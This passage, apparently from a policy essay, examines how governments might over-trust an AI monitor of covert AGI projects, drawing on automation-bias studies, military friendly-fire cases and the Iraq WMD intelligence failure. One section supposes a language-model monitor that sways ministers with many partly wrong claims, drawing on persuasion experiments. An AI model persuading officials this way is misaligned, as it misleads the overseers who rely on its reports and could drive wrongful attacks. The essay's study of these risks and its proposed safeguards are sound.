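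The undecided governments' support would matter most against a country that still needed to import chips, and much less against one that had already stockpiled them. A state could also finish a training run long before export controls affected it. If the accused state were China or the United States, it could use its veto under the draft agreement to keep inspectors out, even if every other member believed the report. The undecided governments would also have to consider retaliation. South Korea or the Netherlands might find the evidence convincing and still ask the United States to act first, or ask what they would receive for losing their sales to China.

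## The view that governments would trust the machine too much

When believing an accusation would have bad consequences for a government, it will look for reasons to doubt it. People who hold the third view worry that a government might instead accept the accusation without checking, because the monitor has been right before or because there seems to be no time. Another state might then bomb the depot even if it really contained frozen fish.

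### How people stop checking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a machine's wrong advice, as a government would if it punished someone the monitor had wrongly accused. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A government might move its own analysts to other work once the monitor was running, then miss a real project that the monitor had also missed. The view is mostly about the first error, but the second could do as much harm, and it might go unnoticed until the project had succeeded.

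According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military explained over-reliance as a matter of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to a machine that seems to work. This is usually sensible, since rechecking a system that is right 99 times in 100 wastes nearly all the effort, but the one error is easy to miss because it looks like the other cases.

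A more accurate machine can therefore make its users worse at catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how quickly trust can build. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

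An AI monitor would begin with no track record, so a government might treat its first accusation with the suspicion that the second view predicts. If inspectors then confirmed ten accusations in a row, the government might accept the eleventh almost without examining it. Both views could therefore be right about the same government at different times.

People also check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI. I therefore expect officials to count the depot's chips themselves but accept the monitor's conclusions about training and aim, where its evidence is weakest. Finding the chips could make this worse, because a monitor that was right about the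 building would seem more likely to be right about the rest.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people rely on AI in a military setting. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

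After five practice attempts with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The other rounds had no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

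The main measure was switching, the share of rounds with advice in which people changed their answer. It was 23 per cent overall. Switching measures reliance and does not by itself show error, because following good advice is the right thing to do. Participants also had reason to want help, since in the practice rounds they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than chance.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it, and their results fit that pattern. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a path from aversion through over-reliance to more balanced use.

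The fall at the top of the curve does not prove that experts had better judgement, since they might simply have been stubborn. But among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the advice rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve is based on few people.

If the curve applies to politicians, a minister who uses a chatbot every day and has had a few briefings probably sits near the peak. That minister is more of a concern than one who has never used AI or one who used to build it. However, the peak is only five points higher than the starting point, so knowledge of AI would explain a small part of how a cabinet behaved.

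Whether participants favored human or AI advice depended on how well the adviser had been tested. They switched their answers more often for a human when the adviser had been well tested, and more often for an AI when it was still in testing. They also relied on advice more in the harder rounds, where they had less to see or less time to look.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

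The paper reports two easily confused measures of how often people changed their answers. The rates in its summary statistics are about twice those in its comparison of advisers, and the paper does not explain the difference. On both measures, the public switched at least one and a half times as often as the cadets.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
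| Changed their answer, comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| – well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate for rounds where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

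The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less-tested one, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This last result is the most useful for a monitor, because it suggests that people with some training will take account of a system's test record if someone tells them about it.

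Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. I doubt that the figures show this. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, which would be about 1,580 and 520. If they did count all of those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would be recorded as rejecting correct advice. The figures for following wrong advice are more reliable, because they count only people who switched.

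Training may not explain why the cadets did better. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can do a task need less advice. Their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But they had volunteered for the study, and they took it three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause. Even if training works, most heads of government have not had the training that West Point cadets receive.

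### Patriot: a person approved the launch

American Patriot missile batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three airmen died.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces these deaths largely to how the US Army used Patriot. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system, because their training relied on rote drills and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the launch, as that mode required.

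A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. Automation bias was therefore not the only cause of the deaths. Still, the Patriot crews had the final say and agreed with the machine, which is a warning against assuming that a monitor is safe because it can only report.

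### Vincennes: what the inquiry found

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS combat system tracked aircraft and could guide missiles towards them. Some people cite the disaster as a case of too much trust in a machine, but Kahn and colleagues say it was the reverse, because AEGIS correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew did not recognise the information.

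Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, and the Secretary of Defense approved its findings on 19 August 1988 (Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the inquiry found that the Vincennes' crew had misinterpreted AEGIS data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing at low speed on a civilian route, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, perhaps to attack.

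This fits neither version well. AEGIS's readings were right and the crew acted on something else, so they did not trust it too much. But "rejected" would suggest that they overruled an answer they knew, and they seem to have misread it during a fight with Iranian gunboats. Correct readings of height and speed also did not establish that the plane was civilian.

A reused track number may explain one of the mistakes, according to Moore County Airport's history page *Today in Aviation History*, a weak source. The computer had reportedly given the airliner's old track number to a descending American jet, so when the captain asked about that number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

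According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. In effect, the captain treated the plane as hostile unless he got evidence within minutes that it was not. A government that expected an attack from a rival's AGI could treat the depot the same way and read an empty car park or a refused visit as confirmation. It might do so even if the monitor's report was full of caveats, so a careful machine would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

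### A monitor that argues its case

Patriot could put a symbol on a screen, whereas a monitor built from a modern language model could answer a minister's questions for as long as the minister wanted, and could be very convincing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes.

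The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI, but this did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

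Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, which a monitor would also do. Suppose a minister asks whether the depot might be a cryptocurrency mine. The monitor could reply in seconds with thirty claims about cooling fans, crates and missing engineers. Some might be wrong, and most might fit a mine equally well, but the minister would probably come away more certain of the accusation. The monitor would then have a good deal of influence over government decisions, even if it had no power to act itself.

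Ministers differ from these participants, who were volunteers in an online survey and weren't told whether they were talking to an AI. The participants were also discussing policy questions, which facts often can't settle. A minister would know that the monitor was a machine and could ask an expert to check its claims. The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points. That would help little in the depot case, because a government would decide within weeks and couldn't undo an air strike if it later became less certain.

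### Weeks instead of seconds

The aircraft experiments tested a very different kind of decision from the one a cabinet would face. Horowitz and Kahn chose their task partly because fairly junior personnel would perform it, rather than senior White House officials. A cabinet considering the depot might have days or weeks, along with lawyers, allies and agencies ready to challenge each other's conclusions. British officials in the exercise by Hughes and colleagues examined AI output more closely than other intelligence, which also counts against simple over-reliance.

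More time should help, but doctors still make these mistakes without a countdown. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease on their own, then could change each answer after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

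When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician held firm in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder, but the result is worrying because a monitor's report on the depot would be full of sources. A genuine photograph of new cooling units might persuade a minister of a claim about AI training that the photograph doesn't support.

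Doctors can also make too little use of AI when they have time to think. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians an hour for up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Extra time evidently does not have a consistent effect on how much people rely on AI.

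These doctors worked alone, but a cabinet is a group, and the best warning for institutions is probably the British Post Office case. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of automation accidents, describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The system involved no AI. The prosecutions went on for more than a decade and involved lawyers and judges, so there was plenty of time to reconsider. Those responsible still found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had become thieves than that the software was wrong. One researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote blames management more than technology, and managers had their own reasons to defend the system. A government that had paid for a monitor and boasted about it would have similar reasons.

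Deliberation therefore protects an innocent state only if somebody uses the time to look for evidence that doesn't come from the machine. A cabinet may also have less time than it would like, because five thousand chips could pass the draft treaty's training limit in under five days. A leader who believed that would feel time pressure much more like the Patriot crew's than a judge's.

### How caveats get lost on the way up

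A leader could rely too heavily on the monitor without using it directly. Suppose the monitor reports its 90 per cent estimate with the caveat that it has never seen a real covert project. An analyst writes that a forbidden training run is "very likely" and that confidence is low. The agency's daily summary has room for only two lines about the depot, so an editor keeps "very likely" and cuts the mention of low confidence. An adviser then tells the president that the intelligence agencies expect a forbidden run. Each person has passed on roughly what they received, but the president now mistakes the machine's judgement for the agencies' own.

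This sequence is an inference from how intelligence reaches leaders. If it is right, the president's attitude to machines hardly matters, because the president does not know that a machine is involved. The problem grows if several agencies and an ally each pass on the same report as their own judgement.

Staff cuts would make such mistakes harder to catch. According to the West Point paper, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than two thousand support staff. A cut that large removes most of the people who might have noticed an error. Those who remain can get out of practice. Investigators of the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic raised a similar concern about pilots who rarely had to fly without automation. After five years of reading the monitor's findings,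 analysts may no longer be good at searching satellite pictures themselves.

An agency may have its own AI system review the monitor's report before an analyst reads it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that check software for security flaws rely too much on the tools they use. The agency would likewise have to find out whether its system relies too much on the monitor before counting the two systems' agreement as a second opinion.

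### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier research found this reduces over-reliance. But in the two aircraft experiments and the one with skin specialists, participants did decide first, and some still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones.

It is also hard to apply to a monitor, because nobody would be looking at the depot without the alarm. An agency could avoid this problem by giving a second team the records of the depot and of twenty ordinary cold stores, without saying which one the monitor had flagged. If the team picked out the depot, that would lend the accusation some support. The comparison might take a day or two and would cost little.

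Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can otherwise increase it. A study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not undo the harm. A list of serial numbers would be a good explanation for the claim about chips, because an inspector could check it against the racks. An essay on why the depot's power use looks like training might make officials more confident without helping them check the claim.

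People seem better at judging when to trust a machine if they can check its steps. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged one AI that used tools in ways they could verify and another that only reasoned. They were less likely to trust wrong answers or distrust right ones when they could verify the AI's tool use. A monitor could similarly show which customs record it had opened and what it found there.

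Training probably helps too, although the West Point results cannot prove it and the Patriot drills show that bad training can do harm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organisations set standards for what users must understand about a system and review their rules whenever the technology changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Officials should therefore see the monitor fail in exercises before they see it succeed and learn its error rates from the start.

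The persuasion experiments suggest a simple limit on the length of a monitor's reports to officials. If short, slow messages reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of human debaters, a one-page limit and written questions might have much the same effect on a monitor. Officials would lose some useful detail, but analysts could still read the full file.

Ministers would be tempted to skip these steps when they were in a hurry, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous. The draft treaty could reduce that danger by letting an alarm count as "credible evidence" to justify an attack only after a team that had not seen the alarm had identified the same site.

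## Iraq, 2002–2003: whether better evidence would have changed the judgement

In March 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq did not have. Experts inside the American government had independently examined some of the evidence and told colleagues it was weak, but a second opinion alone did not prevent the mistake. The memory of it later influenced President Bush's handling of Al Kibar and Europe's response to the warnings about Ukraine.

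The American intelligence agencies made the accusation most fully in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgement they finished on 1 October 2002. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, members of Congress had asked for it only in September, during a debate about military action. The agencies had never before written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

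After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. The most detailed comparison of the group's findings with the estimate is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005). Bush appointed the commission, which Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led, and its staff could read the raw reports as well as the president's daily briefings on Iraq's weapons.

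| Subject | Judgement in October 2002 | Main evidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme (moderate confidence) | Aluminium tubes | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons (high confidence) and mobile factories | One asylum seeker's reports | No mobile factories; Iraq probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
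| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence) and was making more | Satellite pictures of trucks | Iraq destroyed its stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production |

About the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium-alloy tubes. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, which gave the agencies samples to measure and test, better evidence than intelligence services usually have.

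The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, thought the tubes would make poor rocket casings, which made the CIA more confident. But analysts at the Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre Iraqi rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department.

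Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this width could enrich uranium, but not efficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

The most important facts were easy to find. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that the Nasser 81 used this alloy, and the rocket's tubes had the same dimensions as the new ones. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts said they did not know those dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The NIE cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the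 purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser tolerances.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the Army centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story". The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove in some offices, because analysts counted even contradictory facts as support for it.

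The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. It also stressed that all of them thought the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, which was true but did not show that Iraq intended to use them that way. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, quotes the public version of the CIA's case, which began its discussion of the tubes with the points on which all "intelligence experts agree". That version attributed the conventional-weapons explanation only to "some" specialists and did not reveal that the centrifuge experts were among them.

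The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, even though in the months before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes made at home while still trying to buy very precise ones abroad. The Survey Group put this down largely to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers with a demanding boss had tightened the specifications partly to look effective. A monitor with a perfect record of every purchase would still have shown a pattern that made little technical sense.

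The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Most of the other agencies relied mainly on the tubes and gave the uranium reports little weight. The agreement between the department and these agencies therefore looked stronger than it was.

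### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The judgement about biological weapons rested almost entirely on a man whom the CIA had not questioned, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the human intelligence service of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost a hundred reports from him about mobile factories that could make biological weapons. The reports came through German intelligence, which refused to let the Americans interview him.

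The DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether Curveball's reports were credible. The analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible. Each group relied partly on the other, and nobody established whether Curveball had been where he said he was.

There were warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 for a medical check noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By 2001, satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks took through one site. Analysts discounted this evidence because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq might have put the wall up temporarily to deceive satellite surveillance.

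The NIE cited several sources for the mobile factories, but apart from Curveball these were three people who had each supplied a single report. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The NIE also described Curveball as "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his factories were technically possible, but a lay reader would have thought they trusted him.

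The strongest dissent came from the CIA's own operations officers. The division chief responsible for relations with Germany said that a German representative had told him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing things. The representative added that his service would deny this if asked officially. On 19 December one of the chief's subordinates argued heatedly with a CIA biological weapons analyst over whether to rely on Curveball. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the doubts in his written summary.

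The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, and mentioned the problem by telephone to the agency's director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council. McLaughlin does not remember such a warning, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the problem, though he spent days removing doubtful claims from his speech. On 5 February 2003 he presented the claim about mobile factories to the Council.

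Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. He also said he was present at a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. After the invasion he identified parts from his mobile factories in photographs of two captured trailers, but investigators found that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, which analysts had known about for about three years.

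### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about Iraq and uranium from Niger. One contained the purported verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons. After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Both those who believed the reports and those who doubted them could cite his account.

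The documents behind the uranium story reached the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. In the same month, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that they might not be authentic. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and in January they were still answering senior officials' questions about the uranium without mentioning the bureau's doubts. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Africa.

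The IAEA examined the documents and immediately recognised them as forgeries. They contained misspelled words and wrong official titles, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The CIA agreed and withdrew the original reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and found that an Iraqi embassy had turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer to sell some. Trusting the documents is the most famous mistake in the case, but they had little influence on the NIE, which left the uranium claim out of its key judgements. They show how long officials can go without making a simple check when a claim fits what they expect.

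### Trucks outside chemical plants

During the 1990s the agencies thought that Iraq could restart its chemical weapons programme. In October 2002, mainly because of satellite imagery, they judged that it had done so and probably held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it made in the past year.

Analysts relied especially on "Samarra-type" tanker trucks, which they associated with chemical weapons, although a tanker can have an innocent reason to visit a chemical plant. OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* reprints the Commission's finding that analysts relied too heavily on the trucks as a sign that Iraq had resumed its chemical weapons programme.

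The Commission also found that analysts had not realised they might be seeing more activity because satellites were taking more pictures. Suppose a tanker truck visits a plant on one day in ten. A satellite that photographs the plant on 20 days a year will catch the truck about twice, and one that photographs it on 60 days will catch it about six times. The plant seems three times as busy, although nothing there has changed. The analysts needed to know how many pictures had been taken as well as how many showed a truck, and the people who ran the satellites did not explain this clearly enough. The Senate Intelligence Committee reports that the agencies had begun to improve their intelligence collection on Iraq, including imagery, after a study in June 2000.

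The judgement on chemical weapons drew less open dissent than the one on the tubes. The DIA wrote in September 2002 that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, but it joined the NIE's judgement a few weeks later. In the NIE, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

The public saw a more confident version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* notes that the unclassified paper appeared three days after the NIE, with almost identical key judgements. But the public paper dropped some of the wording that marked them as judgements. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of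 Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opens with "Iraq has continued". The public paper also left out the admission about the stockpile.

### What the inspectors found

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and on 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Blix had reported in February that his inspectors had found no evidence of remaining weapons or significant programmes. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), the Iraq Survey Group, which had a staff of more than 1,200, later confirmed this assessment.

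Governments therefore had better evidence before the war, gathered by people who had visited the sites. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

The evidence did not prevail partly because American analysts had an explanation whenever inspectors found nothing. The CIA told a senior policymaker that earlier inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" showed that the mobile factories were well hidden. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explaining Uncertainties*, the NIE listed "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs" among its high-confidence judgements. Because analysts were already sure they were missing something, they would learn very little from another search that found nothing.

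The analysts had some reason to think this way. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had expected. Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons, after inspectors confronted it with evidence of suspicious imports and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The agencies had underestimated Iraq twice and were determined not to do so again.

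The inspectors also faced a much harder task than the Americans at Kumchang-ni, who could walk through every tunnel in two days. The charge against Iraq concerned a country about the size of California. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017) points out that more inspections would have come closer to the truth but could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed.

The war also had its own timetable, which according to Jervis depended on military logistics, the approach of hot weather and the difficulty of maintaining political support. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, believed that Saddam would never change. As far as Jervis could tell, nobody had considered what relations with Iraq would be like if the weapons programmes had stopped but Saddam was still in power. If the inspectors had reported that there were no weapons programmes, neither government would have had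 a policy for that result.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present. It had at first meant to keep part of its biological programme, and it went on hiding equipment and documents for years. When it later told the truth about the destruction, it could not prove its account. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions, so many Iraqi officials could not have reassured a foreign spy even if they had wanted to.

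Saddam also had two conflicting aims. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that he wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. To end sanctions, he had to convince the world that he had disarmed. But a passage quoted in *What the Duelfer report actually says* suggests that he also wanted to look strong to his enemies at home and abroad, above all Iran. A reputation for having hidden weapons helped him do that.

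Saddam also misjudged the danger. *United Nations Bound*, in War and Decision, cites a study of interviews with him and captured Iraqi officials, which found he had persuaded himself that the United States would not go all the way to Baghdad to overthrow him. He therefore probably thought it was safe to leave a little ambiguity about his weapons.

A state accused by an AI monitor could end up in Iraq's position. If its officials had scrapped five thousand chips without witnesses, foreign analysts tracking its chips would still count them as missing. A government might also let rivals believe it was close to AGI to deter them. In either case, a monitor that correctly detected secrecy could wrongly infer that the state had a covert AGI project.

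### Three explanations for the failure

The WMD Commission blamed the analysts' assumptions and their poor checking of sources. It thought their original suspicion was reasonable, given Iraq's history, but found that the suspicion had hardened into a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the assessments, and analysts universally denied that pressure had changed their judgements. In its cover letter, the commission told Bush that the intelligence professionals had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong".

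Two earlier investigations supported much of this. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate committee found the main judgements overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee also blamed "groupthink", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). The Arms Control Association quotes Lord Butler's review in Britain as criticising "over-reliance" on questionable human sources. The review found no deliberate distortion in the government's public dossier, according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004).

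The dates give this explanation some support. In 2000, before Bush took office, American agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat because of Curveball, so pressure from his administration cannot have caused that increase.

The political scientist Robert Jervis is more forgiving towards the analysts. His earlier review of the official reports, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), argued that the analysts' inferences were wrong but more reasonable at the time than the alternatives, and that their main fault was to state them with too much certainty. Better work would have made the analysts less confident, but they would probably still have thought that Iraq had some weapons. Jervis also warns about hindsight. If troops had found active weapons programmes in 2003, few people would have cared that the agencies had been overconfident or had exaggerated their sources'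 reliability.

The evidence for his view is that intelligent people in several countries made similar errors. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years and concealed real programmes, so it was easier to suspect him than to clear him. But the view does not fit the case of the tubes well. Their dimensions were on record, the CIA had declined to look up a rocket's specifications, and the Energy Department had already made the more reasonable inference.

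Critics of both governments argue that politics was more to blame. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered the pressure on analysts "unusually intense". Rovner (2012) describes a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers, and blames policy pressure for how the agencies treated their worst-case scenarios. According to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole National Intelligence Estimate at the time, and the campaign to sell the war to the public had begun before the agencies wrote it.

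The critics also doubt that the Commission could have cleared the politicians. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the Commission's statement that it was "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that, as a result, nobody could say whether analysts had been pushed too little or too much.

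Some of the Commission's own evidence points towards pressure. An Energy Department analyst insisted there had been none, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball repeated his doubts by e-mail. A superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said.

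British leaders also claimed more than their intelligence supported. In his foreword to the September 2002 dossier, Blair called Iraq a current and serious threat to Britain. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* reports Chilcot's finding that this was Blair's own belief, not the view of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which saw Iraq mainly as a regional and internal danger. The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that leaders had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

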